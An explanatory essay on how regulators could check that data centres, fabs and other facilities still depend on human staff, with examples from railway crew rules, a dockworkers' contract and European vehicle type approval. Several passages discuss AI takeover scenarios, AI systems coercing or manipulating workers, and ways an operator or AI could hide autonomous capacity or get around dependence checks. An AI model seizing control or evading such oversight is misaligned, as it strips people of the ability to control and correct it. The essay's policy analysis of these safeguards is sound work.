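# Checking whether a facility depends on human staff: type approval, inspection and staff-withdrawal tests

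## Why a regulator would check whether facilities need people

AI hardware depends on a great deal of human work. Technicians replace failed parts in data centres, engineers maintain the equipment in chip plants (fabs), and other people mine quartz, build power stations and repair the grid. Some people concerned about AI risk see this dependence as a safeguard, because an AI system that turned against people would lose the labour that keeps it running. Robots and better software could reduce that dependence. A government that wanted to preserve it might pass a law requiring certain facilities to keep needing people, and would then have to check whether they did. A company that had secretly automated its plant, and could lose its licence for doing so, would have good reason to make the plant look more dependent on staff than it was.

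### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, described the extreme case of this erosion in her newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* in January 2026. She calls it a completely self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To meet this standard, robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings just to keep the existing systems running. The AIs might run more copies on the same hardware for a while by making their software more efficient, but to grow further they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources. Cotra wrote that AI systems at the time clearly lacked the abilities to do this.

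Cotra's definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. An AI system might be capable of running every step of its own production and still be unable to survive alone, because humans still built and maintained the power plants and there were too few robots to replace them. Cotra expects any such gap between what AI can do and what has been built to close fast. She thinks AI companies, fabs and their equipment suppliers will race to automate, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. A law that kept facilities dependent on people would be an attempt to keep that gap open.

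The argument for treating the gap as a safety margin is that AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, reached a similar conclusion from a more sceptical position. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he describes how his team tried to work out whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They concluded that it would need four things: the objective itself, control of the key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions, and the ability to carry on without human support. The last condition is not met while AI still needs people, so on this account the attempt would fail.

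How much protection dependence on human staff gives is disputed. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer, argues that an AI would not need to hurry, since humans who had lost control would probably never regain it. On that view, an AI could take power first and build its robots afterwards. Cotra herself thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep robust control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks, and she notes that they could manipulate or coerce people into building what they lacked. Dependence is much weaker protection against AI ruling humanity than against AI outliving it.

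The same arrangement could arise in an ordinary business. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note on how fast robots might multiply, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect a stage of "AI-directed human labour" to come before fully autonomous robot factories, because it needs smarter AI but no advances in robotics. Manual workers would carry phones with cameras and microphones, and an AI would watch them work and advise them in real time. They guess, very roughly, that this could raise physical output about tenfold. A factory at that stage might have a full staff, none of whom understood or directed the work. It would still depend completely on humans, so it would not break a rule about dependence.

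The number of people needed also matters. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview in *Asterisk* with Cotra and Lee, Cotra guesses that the present AI population requires tens of millions of humans. No conspiracy could recruit or coerce that many people without anyone noticing. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors becomes a serious possibility. Dependence on people can therefore stop being a useful safeguard well before it disappears.

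### When it might happen

Timothy B. Lee, the other party to that interview, is a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

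Lee's case rests mostly on how slowly physical technology spreads. Six years before the interview, he looked at Starship's sidewalk delivery robots and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but the robots are still not everywhere, although he can't name a breakthrough that the hardware needed. He thinks humanoid robots are harder because they lack the touch and dexterity of a human hand, and they wear out. He thinks the job requires a hundred million or a billion cheap, repairable machines, and that getting there would take ten to twenty years even after a working prototype existed. He also points to knowledge that nobody has written down. He says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the fabs.

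Cotra replied that humanoid robots already exist in the thousands or tens of thousands and are useless mainly because the AI controlling them is poor, and she expects that part to improve fastest. She said companies will train AI on the unwritten knowledge of fab workers because it is profitable, and more intelligent systems will work out unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. The delivery robot is perhaps not the best guide, because delivery is a low-margin business. Clara Collier, the interviewer, suggested that the incentive to automate a leading fab is much stronger. Lee was not sure that people were what limited a fab's output.

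The disagreement matters less to a regulator than it might seem from the numbers, because both forecasts include a period when machines do most of the work but people still do some of it. Lee expects specialised robots to take over 95 to 99 percent of a typical job, with a person kept on to carry parts, unload trucks and repair what breaks. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, many robots are in use, humans still do odd tasks, and nobody is sure how irreplaceable those humans are. This period may come soon and be short if Cotra is right about the dates, but it could last for decades if Lee is right.

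Cotra would like somebody to map the whole chain of AI production, count how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and track that number over time. Counting employees would not be enough. A worker may carry parts to a robot because no machine can do it, because a machine that can is next door but not installed, or because the law requires a person to do it. The payroll would look the same in all three cases, so somebody has to find out what would happen if the worker stopped.

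### Autonomy limits in law and in proposals

An autonomy limit is a legal rule that a facility or machine must not be able to operate beyond a stated point without human labour. Such a rule might require a data centre to lose half its computing capacity within thirty days of its maintenance staff leaving. The rule would require human dependence, which means roughly that output falls soon after particular people stop working.

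No jurisdiction appears to have an autonomy limit for AI facilities. The most sweeping AI bill before the United States Congress is *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Their summary of the bill defines what it would ban by the AI system's capabilities, such as matching human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or being able to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, and does not mention facility staffing. According to Reason's critical article *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would also forbid any system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. American states have been legislating about data centres for other reasons. MultiState,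 a firm that tracks state policy, reported in July 2026 that New York's governor had imposed a one-year ban on new construction and that California was considering a bill to make data centres reach community benefit agreements with unions.

The closest parallel in form comes from trucking. Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating Trends and Challenges in State Regulation of Workplace Technologies* mentions union-sponsored bills that would stop companies from running autonomous commercial trucks without a human operator in the vehicle. These bills would require a person to be present, whereas an autonomy limit would require the person to be necessary. Presence is much easier to enforce, because a police officer can check it by looking into the cab but can't tell from that whether the truck could drive itself without the operator.

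*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, from RAND (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), makes a similar proposal. It suggests that governments could ban completely autonomous end-to-end operations that manufacture, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, where the economic or social benefits cannot justify the extreme risks. It acknowledges that bans on robotic capabilities would be hard to enforce. Malicious actors might build forbidden systems, law-abiding companies might meet a ban's strict definition but evade its intent, and there may be too many robots for auditors and inspectors to keep up with.

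The closest proposal for checking comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which catalogues ways states could verify each other's promises about AI. Its appendix suggests that countries agree to monitor the production and distribution of robots and their components, as early warning of many types of automation. Monitors would see high-level financial data that is normally private, which raises problems of its own, and would make occasional physical inspections. Scher and Thiergart rate the measure's feasibility "High" and estimate that it would take one to two years to design and implement.

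The "high" rating means only that they know of no major technological hurdle. All their estimates assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which they call a very optimistic assumption, and they have low confidence in most of the figures. They expect the monitoring to be fairly easy because robots bought for economic reasons will be in widespread use, which makes them easier to track than a secret robotics programme would be. An operator hiding its automation is much more like the secret programme. Even an accurate count of the robots delivered to a factory would not show whether the factory could run on them alone. The proposal would give a government a reason to look harder at certain sites, but the government would still need a way to inspect them.

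### Ways of checking

Governments and industries have long checked claims that they have reason to doubt. This is called conformity assessment, and it covers any procedure for establishing that a product, process or site meets stated requirements. For example, the law might require an electric kettle to switch itself off before it boils dry.

Under self-certification, the maker tests its own kettles and signs a declaration that they comply. This is only as reliable as the maker's honesty and its fear of being found out. Under type approval, the maker has to send sample kettles and technical documents to an authority, and may not sell any kettles until the authority has approved the design. The approval covers every kettle of that design, most of which nobody outside the factory will ever test, so a maker can defeat it by sending in good samples and selling something cheaper. In an inspection,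 an official examines a particular thing or place, for example by taking a kettle off a shop shelf and letting it boil, or by watching workers fit the cut-off switches at the factory. In an audit, an auditor examines the maker's system by asking what procedure the factory has for testing switches, whether the records show that workers follow it, and what happened to the batches that failed. People use "inspection" and "audit" loosely, and what many industries call an unannounced audit is an inspection without advance notice of the date.

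For AI, most of the thinking so far concerns inspection. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes visits to declared data centres, where inspectors could read the chips' activity logs to check whether the chips are being used for their declared purpose. Its precedents include inspections that start with a site tour, followed by a detailed plan, a physical examination and a review of records. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that arms-control inspectors rely heavily on looking, counting, measuring with tape measures and tipping cans of nuclear material to feel the weight. They use radiation detectors and laboratory samples to find subtler violations.

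These methods suit things an inspector can count or measure, but whether a facility needs its staff depends on what would happen if they left. The direct test is to send the staff home and watch, much as one tests a kettle by letting it boil. A kettle behaves the same way whoever is in the room, but an operator can arrange for the plant to stop when the staff leave, even if it could run without them.

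Any such check will sometimes be wrong. A false alarm is a finding that a facility can run without people when it cannot. A missed violation is a finding that a facility needs people when it does not. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. If the regulator treats three days of unattended running as a violation, it will catch more autonomous plants, but it will also flag plants that kept going only because they had full tanks and automatic controls. A thirty-day threshold would flag fewer plants that need people, but it would also miss some that don't.

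When violations are rare, most of the facilities a test flags may be innocent, even if the test is fairly accurate. A country might have 1,000 facilities that need their staff and 10 that secretly do not. A test that catches 90 percent of the violators and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest would flag 59 facilities, 9 of them violators and 50 innocent. Fewer than one in six flags would be correct, and one violator would still pass. A regulator could accept that if a flag led only to a closer look, but not if it led to closure.

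Missed violations are sometimes tolerable too. Scher and Thiergart make this point about software filters that would scan the use of an AI model for forbidden requests. A violator would probably need many requests, and catching one would expose a substantial breach, so a filter that misses most of them may be good enough. If each request had an independent 1 percent chance of detection, 300 requests would give a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one. An inspector looking for hidden autonomous capacity, an undeclared ability to operate without people, does not get such repeated chances, because the owner may leave the capacity unused for years. A second visit with the same method would probably miss it for the same reason as the first.

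## What it means for a facility to depend on its staff

A staff-withdrawal test can show whether a facility depends on its staff only if the regulator has defined dependence beforehand. The result depends on how long the test lasts, since almost any factory will run unattended for a minute and almost none would run for a century. A usable definition has to specify which staff leave, what the facility still receives from outside, how far output must fall to count as dependence, and how long the test lasts.

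### A definition that a regulator could test

Let H be the people who stop work, and S the supplies that still arrive, such as electricity, water and spare parts. Let Q(t) be the plant's output t days after they stop, as a share of its normal output. The regulator picks an output floor q and a horizon of T days. The plant is dependent, relative to H, S, q and T, if Q(t) falls below q by day T when nobody takes over the work of the people in H.

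Suppose that a data centre loses half a percent of its working servers each day when nobody repairs them. Its output is Q(t) = 0.995^t, which is 86 percent after 30 days and 41 percent after 180. Let H be everyone who works at the site, including contractors, and let S be grid electricity, cooling water and a network connection. With a floor of 50 percent and a horizon of 30 days, this data centre does not depend on its staff. Changing H, S, the floor or the horizon can reverse this result.

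| Change | What happens | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | Output is still 86 percent on day 30 | Not dependent |
| Raise the floor q to 90 percent | Output drops below the floor on day 22 | Dependent |
| Extend the horizon T to 180 days | Output drops below 50 percent on day 139 | Dependent |
| Take grid electricity out of S | The backup generators run out of fuel on day 3 | Dependent |
| Add to H the engineers in another city who restart the control software | The software locks up in the second week and nobody restarts it | Dependent |

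Raising the floor, lengthening the horizon, enlarging the group of people or shortening the list of supplies can make an independent plant count as dependent, but hardly ever does the reverse. An operator who wanted to keep automating under an autonomy limit would therefore have reason to lobby for all four changes.

The list of supplies is especially easy to abuse. Without grid power, the data centre stops on day 3 whether or not its technicians are there. To attribute the stoppage to missing staff, the regulator has to compare the data centre's output with what it would have produced on the same supplies with everyone at work.

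Cotra's self-sufficient AI population could survive the most extreme settings, where H is every human being, S is empty because nobody is left to send anything, the horizon has no end, and output includes new AI systems as well as the old ones. A single plant can be independent at milder settings and still belong to a supply chain that needs people. In the interview with Cotra and Lee, Lee points out that if a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the work that robots can't. A fab that could run itself would still stop when such supplies ran out. A law might therefore keep AI systems dependent on people by covering only a few kinds of plant, provided the systems could not stockpile or replace what those plants made.

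Output can also fall and then recover, for example if a plant stopped for a week while its robots learned the absent workers' jobs. The definition above would class that plant as dependent, although it would no longer need staff after the first week. Cotra allows for something like this when she writes that AI systems left without people to maintain the power grid might find a creative solution. A regulator worried about AI outliving humanity should therefore class a facility as dependent only if its output also stays below the floor until day T.

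### Presence, legal duty and need

A freight train illustrates the difference between having staff, being required to have them, and needing them. A conductor riding in the cab is present whether or not the train could run without one. American federal rules require a second crew member on most trains, so the railroad may be breaking the law if the conductor stays at home, but the locomotive can still pull the train.

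Built-in dependence comes from a control that stops the machine unless a person acts. Many locomotives have one, called an alerter. It monitors what the engineer does, sounds alarms if it detects no activity for a while, and finally applies the brakes, according to the Eleventh Circuit's judgment on the crew rules, *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). Such controls can be cheap to add. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), explaining its crew rules in the Federal Register (2024), cites a railroad association's estimate of about $20,000 to fit a locomotive with an alerter.

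A facility is functionally dependent on its staff when only people can do some necessary task. The FRA's example, which the court repeated, is that only a second crew member can effectively do certain safety jobs, such as securing a train with a hand brake.

Measuring actual output does not separate these cases. A law-abiding railroad would stop the train when the conductor left, and Q(t) would fall to zero for purely legal reasons. So Q(t) has to mean the output the plant could achieve if whoever or whatever controlled it tried to keep it running, legally or not. This is much harder to observe than actual output.

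The argument that dependence protects people from AI needs this stricter meaning. An AI system that had turned against humans would not shut down a plant to comply with staffing rules, and it would not need workers whose jobs its robots could do. Functional dependence supports the argument for as long as it lasts, but built-in dependence supports it only if the AI and its robots can't remove the control. A software setting that the AI administers might last a few seconds, while a lock built into every chip might last until somebody made chips without it.

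One advantage of built-in dependence is that a law can create it. Functional dependence disappears as machines improve, and a government could preserve it only by barring from the plant any machines that would do the staff's work.

A separate argument for keeping people in a facility is that they might notice something wrong and raise the alarm. To do that, they have to be present and understand what they are looking at, but the facility does not have to depend on their labour. A law with this aim could reasonably be a simple staffing rule.

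### Hard cases

An otherwise automatic plant might shut down unless a guard presses a button once a day. The plant depends on the guard only if its machines could not find a way around the button before day T, for example by using a relay or a robot finger to press it. If they could, the plant is not dependent, even if output falls to zero by the second day after the guard leaves and the plant looks dependent at any floor and almost any horizon. The guard may not be much use as a watcher either. When railroads argued that an engineer alone could acknowledge electronic instructions by pressing a button on a moving train, the FRA replied in the Federal Register that doing so "does not provide evidence of comprehension".

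A plant run from a control room 500 kilometres away may have nobody on site. If H covers only people at the plant, there is nobody to withdraw, and the plant counts as independent even if a hundred remote operators control every machine in it. H therefore has to include anyone who sends the plant commands, wherever they are. Software could send the same commands over the network, and the machines would respond in the same way, so inspecting the plant alone would not show whether people or software were running it. Cutting the connection would not show this either, because the plant would stop in both cases. A regulator would have to examine both the plant and whatever sends it commands.

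The factories that Davidson and Hadshar expect, where unskilled workers follow an AI's spoken instructions, are a harder case because they do need their staff. Cotra asked Lee about an AI population sustained by a thousand such workers. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, but he agreed that such an arrangement could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything humans can. He hopes that people would not put up with it. A factory run this way would stop if everyone left but keep running if only the engineers and managers left. Comparing the two withdrawals would show whether it needed people for their knowledge or only for their manual labor.

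A facility's dependence on its staff gives more protection when the staff are hard to replace. If a plant needs specialists with ten years of training, a few hundred of them could stop it by refusing to work. If anyone who can follow instructions will do, the operator can replace those who refuse, and H, the group whose refusal would stop the plant, has to include everyone who might take the job.

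The assessment should include anything that could start work before day T, such as idle robots in a locked store. Output falls when the workers leave if the store stays shut, but if something opens the door, the robots may have taken over by the evening. They count because Q(t) is the output that the plant could achieve if its controller tried. If the operator has not declared them, they are hidden autonomous capacity. The lock matters only for the time it adds. An electronic lock that the plant's own computers control adds none, and a padlock adds the time it takes to cut. The same reasoning applies to robots in a supplier's warehouse two days away, if deliveries are on the list of supplies, and to a software update that would let the existing robots do more.

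Finally, a site may be able to run for three months on spare parts. Suppose the data centre from the earlier example gets robots that replace every failed server from a stock that lasts 90 days. Output stays at 100 percent until the stock runs out, then falls by half a percent a day as before, dropping below 50 percent on day 229. With a horizon of 180 days, the stock changes the verdict from dependent to not dependent. The site still can't make or fetch parts without people, and its operator could delay the drop further just by storing more of them. A rule could limit the stock, or start counting days when the stock runs out. How long a real test can wait is a problem of test design.

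### The dockworkers' contract

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the union of dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts, has a contract that resembles an autonomy limit. The *Master Contract* for 2024 to 2030, between the ILA and the port employers' alliance USMX, bans fully automated terminals and fully automated container-handling equipment. It defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". Read literally, the ban would allow a terminal where one person interacted with the process at one point.

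The human part of a facility's work can be small. In *The ILA's Fight Against Automation*, Daggett, the union's executive vice president, argues against the rail-mounted cranes that stack containers in terminal yards, which the employers called semi-automated. He says 95 percent of the cranes' work is automated. The crane lifts, carries and stacks containers by itself, and an operator steps in only for the last six feet, when it lowers a container onto a truck. Daggett asks how long it will be before employers automate those six feet as well.

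Daggett was bargaining, and had reason to make the cranes sound as automatic as possible. But his description shows that the definition of dependence is missing a measure of output. If the operators of such cranes walked out, truck loading would stop at once, but the number of crane movements might hardly change until the stacks were full. The regulator has to choose a measure that reflects what the plant is for.

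The contract that came out of those talks lets existing yard cranes operate as before. Operators of new yard cranes may work remotely, but they must control the vertical and horizontal movement of the cargo when a crane is serving ships or trucks. There must be at least one operator per machine whenever ship and gate work happen at the same time. The contract also bans remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, the large ones that unload ships.

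These clauses require people to take part, but they do not require that a crane be unable to work without its operator. A crane with a complete automatic mode that nobody switched on would seem to comply. According to an appendix, operators with cameras and anti-sway controls can place containers in two-inch gaps about as precisely as automation can. That is a reason to let people do the work, but it assumes that machines could do it too.

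Staffing figures also would not show whether a facility depends on its staff. According to Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Labor Requirement in Conventional versus Fully Automated Terminals*, automation can cut the labour needed per dock crane by 50 to 60 percent. By contrast, the employers' report, USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024), describes a terminal that could once handle 775,000 containers and nearly doubled its volume with new yard cranes, while hours worked rose equally. But employers and the union negotiate staffing levels, so the hours partly reflect what they agreed and can't show how many people the terminal needs.

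To enforce these rules, USMX and the union must settle the staffing of new technology, by negotiation or arbitration, before an employer buys it. The union can then demand that a jointly chosen auditor check whether the equipment performs as the employer said it would. A terminal in violation pays $10,000 a day, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the dockworkers may stop work. Stopping work would be least effective against the worst offender, because a terminal that could secretly operate without dockworkers would lose little.

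### The train-crew rules

The federal train crew rules come closer to testing whether staff are needed. eCFR's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) sets a default of two crew members per train. Some operations are exempt, and smaller railroads can start certain one-person operations by giving notice and adopting safety rules. Other railroads can petition to run with one person if they show that this would be "as safe or safer" than running with two, which means showing that safety does not depend on the second person.

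The second crew member is needed for safety. Most trains could carry on at full speed without that person, so Q(t) would stay at 1 and the train would not depend on them in the sense defined above. Nuclear regulators also treat safety separately, with a category for plants that need no human action to stay safe. An autonomy limit concerns whether the machine keeps working, so a crew member who makes a train safer without helping it move would not satisfy it.

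Proving either kind of need is difficult. Average train crews shrank from around five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s. The Eleventh Circuit traces the present rules to 2013, when a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people. In 2019 the FRA dropped a proposed two-person rule because its accident data did not establish that one-person crews were less safe. When it adopted a two-person rule in 2024, railroads sued, arguing that the agency could regulate only "as necessary" and had no data showing that the rule was necessary. The court rejected this argument in August 2026. It held that the phrase gives the agency discretion and does not set a strict standard of evidence, so the FRA could require a second person without first proving that trains were more dangerous with one.

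The crew rules are also less strict about machines than they look. They exempt trains that a person drives by remote control. AGORA's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)* (2024), a copy of part of the FRA's explanation, states that earlier federal regulations do not explicitly require a human operator, although the agency assumed there would be one when it wrote them. The crew rules do not regulate autonomous operation as such, but a railroad would need a waiver from them to run a train with nobody aboard. The FRA also considers a train whose single crew member would mainly be there to apply the emergency brake if the automatic system made an error. The agency thought no American railroad had yet shown that it could do without such a person. If a test measured only freight delivered, that person would appear unnecessary.

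The most useful part of the dispute for an autonomy limit may be the argument over what conductors do. Union Pacific planned to replace some on-board conductors with "expeditors", ground workers who would each look after several trains in an area. It described a conductor's job as mostly preparing trains for departure and occasionally fixing minor mechanical faults. The FRA replied in the Federal Register that the railroad had oversimplified the job. An expeditor would not ride with the train, call out signals, watch for dangers beside the track or check that the engineer was alert.

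Both sides knew the work well and still could not agree on a list of tasks. A regulator who tried to list what people do in a fab should expect a similar argument, but with the company's incentives reversed. Union Pacific wanted smaller crews, so it gained by making the conductor's job sound small and showing the FRA what its technology could do. An operator under an autonomy limit would gain by making its workers' jobs sound large and saying little about its technology.

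## Type approval of vehicles that must stop when the driver is absent

Many new cars can steer, brake and change lanes by themselves, but international rules require them to stop if the driver ignores the road for too long. The control that stops the car creates a built-in dependence on the driver, like the button a guard had to press once a day to keep a plant running. European authorities check that this control works during type approval, before the manufacturer may sell the car.

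### The approval procedure

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) sets the rules for cars with driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. The regulation comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts a forum where governments agree on common vehicle standards.

A manufacturer applies to one country's type approval authority. It sends documents that explain the system's basic design and its connections to the rest of the car, and it declares what each feature does, at what speeds and in what conditions. It must also declare the system's limits. If the system cannot detect when it has reached one of these limits, the manufacturer must explain why this is safe. For example, a system designed for dry roads might not detect ice.

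The manufacturer also submits one car to represent the whole type, a group of vehicles that share essentials such as the design of the assistance system. The authority can test the car or have it tested by a technical service, an outside organisation that it designates. Testers drive the car on a track and on public roads. Auditors check the manufacturer's documents to see how it designed the system and addressed possible failures. Simulations can count as evidence if the manufacturer shows that the simulator is credible.

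The authority needs the audit as well as a driving test because, according to UNECE, some requirements are hard to verify by observing how the system performs and easier to verify by examining its design. The regulation uses the phrase "shall be designed to" for these requirements, which include keeping the driver engaged.

If the car meets the requirements, the authority must approve it. The authority must first check conformity of production, meaning that the manufacturer has a reliable way of making every car match the approved one. Inspectors can check the factory's controls at any time and normally do so every two years. If the cars do not match, the authority can withdraw the approval.

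Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must report serious crashes as soon as practical, notify the authority of every modification to the type, and file a report at least once a year. This report gives the distance driven with the system active, the number of times the system switched itself off because of a fault or because it had exceeded its limits, and the number of times it responded to a driver who ignored its warnings.

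In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are in use, according to the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. This can work for safety because a defective car eventually crashes and somebody investigates. It would work much less well for an autonomy limit, because a plant with hidden robots might run for years without any failure that would prompt an investigation.

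### When the driver looks away

Regulation 171 lets the system operate only while the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the system can monitor them. It has to track where the driver is looking and whether their hands are on the wheel. Looking at the dashboard counts as looking away. Suppose that a driver travelling at 100 km/h turns to read a phone and never looks back. The car must respond by these deadlines:

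| Seconds since the driver looked away | What the car must have done | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Told the driver to look at the road | 139 metres |
| 8 | Repeated this more insistently, with a sound or vibration | 222 metres |
| 13 | Told the driver to take over the controls immediately | 361 metres |
| 18 | Begun its response to an unavailable driver, which ends in a stop | 500 metres |

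A manufacturer may design the system to act sooner or skip a stage. If a driver watches the road but takes their hands off the wheel, the system can wait longer, making the first request by 10 seconds, making the stronger one by 20 and starting the stopping response by 30. If a driver triggers this response more than once, the manufacturer must have a way to keep the system off for the rest of the trip.

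The car has to stop safely, not just cut its engine at 18 seconds. If it has certain lane-changing features, it must also be able to move to a slower lane or the emergency lane of a motorway. So the rule that makes the car depend on its driver also requires it to drive for a short time without one. A law for factories would probably have the same problem. A chip plant that stopped as soon as its staff left might ruin its equipment or leak toxic gas. The regulator would have to allow enough automation for an orderly shutdown, and some of that automation could also help to keep the plant running.

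The driver can end the sequence by looking back at the road, perhaps for as little as a fifth of a second. The regulation requires manufacturers to deal with drivers who keep glancing up and down, but doesn't specify how. An autonomy limit that restarted with each technician's visit would have a similar weakness, because an operator could send somebody in every few weeks.

The monitor also detects only physical signs of inattention. UNECE acknowledges that the monitor cannot directly detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it. According to the regulation's introduction, the better the system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less closely they will supervise it.

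These deadlines come from the original version of the regulation, which entered into force in September 2024. That version left blank the provisions for driving with hands off the wheel and for manoeuvres that the car starts by itself. *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), a letter from the road-safety group European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), refers to a first series of amendments and to a forthcoming second series that would expand what these systems may do. Cars approved under the later versions may have to meet different deadlines.

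These deadlines give no information about Q(t), which here is how far a car could get if whatever controlled it tried to keep going. A car that stops by the deadlines looks dependent on its driver because the distance it covers soon falls to zero, but it may still be able to drive on without one.

### When the driver does not take over

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car without requiring the driver to supervise. The driver may be able to use the car's screen for something else. These systems may operate only on roads that bar pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original regulation limited them to 60 km/h, and a later version raised the limit to 130 km/h.

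When the system reaches a situation it is not meant to handle, it asks the driver to take over. Under the regulation, this request is a "transition demand". The situation may be known in advance, as with a motorway exit, or unexpected, as with roadworks or a load that has fallen off a truck. The car must switch off whatever the driver was doing on its screen. If the driver does not take over, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre and must be able to stop. Systems that drive faster than 60 km/h must also be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre.

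A car under Regulation 171 must stop if nobody is watching, even on a straight and empty road. A car under Regulation 157 may continue until it needs the driver to take over. This is closer to functional dependence, because the system may be unable to get through roadworks, for example. But some of the limits come from the regulation and others from the manufacturer's own declaration. A car that requests a driver at a motorway exit may be unable to drive through the town beyond it, or it may have software that could do so but isn't approved to. A tester who sat in the driver's seat and ignored the request would see the same stop in both cases.

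Regulation 157 also requires a data recorder that can establish how the system and the driver interacted. A factory could have a similar recorder that logs every request its machines make for human help. Over a year, the log would show a regulator much more about the human work than a list of job titles would. An operator could still program the machines to request help they did not need.

### The approval of Tesla's FSD Supervised

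On 10 April 2026, RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD Supervised, for use in the Netherlands. It was the first European authority to approve the system, which it classes as driver assistance. Drivers do not have to hold the wheel, but they must watch the road and keep their hands free to take over. The system warns drivers who do not pay attention, and if they still do not, it becomes unavailable for a while.

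FSD Supervised did not fit Regulation 171, so RDW used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology. *ADAS L2 developments* (Gouweleeuw and Mostert, 2026), a set of RDW slides, describes the newest "end-to-end" driver assistance systems, in which one large machine-learning model turns sensor data into commands to the car. Engineers can't always hold such a model to specific limits, and traditional tests suit it poorly because they assume that a result can be repeated. A regulator might have the same trouble with an AI that ran a factory.

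To get an exemption, the manufacturer must say which requirements its technology conflicts with and why, then prove with test results that the car is at least as safe as one that meets those requirements. According to Gouweleeuw and Mostert, officials then decide which exemptions the technology needs, assess the manufacturer's data and studies, and verify them with simulations, track tests and drives on public roads. The process includes a driving exam for the system and a check that the results are statistically relevant.

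RDW assessed FSD Supervised for more than 18 months. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, testing lasted over 3,000 hours and included more than 1,000 of RDW's own test runs, some in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system, and compared data from test cars with data from recent Teslas that lacked it. After the approval, RDW made Tesla report every month instead of every year.

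European and American cars run different software. RDW says that the two versions of FSD Supervised are not comparable and that evidence from America does not transfer directly to Europe. This limits what Tesla can conclude about European cars from its American safety record, and what critics can conclude from American crashes. It also means that a car's model is not enough to determine what the car can do.

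In its letter, ETSC asked for evidence that FSD Supervised prevented more crashes than the emergency braking and lane-keeping that European cars must already have. It also asked whether the monitor would notice a driver holding a smartphone, and whether RDW had applied the normal rules to the parts of the system that did not need an exemption. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge*, ETSC argued that people become worse at supervising a system as it appears more capable, and that driver monitoring can reduce this effect but not remove it. It added that American regulators were investigating whether FSD ran red lights and whether it failed to warn drivers when its cameras were not working properly.

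Officials in other countries had doubts too. The Star's *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a Swedish investigator who was surprised that the system was allowed to speed. A Finnish official asked whether Tesla really meant to let people drive hands-free on icy roads at 80 km/h.

Reuters also reported that Tesla had shown misleading safety statistics to RDW and other agencies. The Dutch transport minister denied in parliament that RDW had based its approval on them, according to Stockopedia's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*. RDW replied that it had checked how Tesla collected its data, had its own experts review the statistical analysis, and tested the system independently. It added that nearly 40,000 Teslas had by then driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands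 "without any relevant incidents".

That last figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. If ordinary cars had five fatal crashes per billion kilometres, they would average 0.12 over 24 million kilometres, so even a system somewhat worse than a human driver would probably have a clean record over that distance. The test runs are probably better evidence, but outsiders can't fully judge them. RDW says it cannot always give substantive information because manufacturers share commercially sensitive material with it. A chipmaker's account of which tasks in its fab still need people would be at least as sensitive.

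Approval for the whole EU requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. The vote on Tesla's assisted driving system expected in October 2026 did not take place. *Tesla repousse encore l'arrivée de son FSD dans l'Union européenne* (Loupia, 2026) reported that the committee had set aside only 25 minutes on 6 October for further discussion. *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026) gives 15 December as the new date. France, previously one of the system's most vocal critics, now says it will vote in favour. A rejection would cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given.

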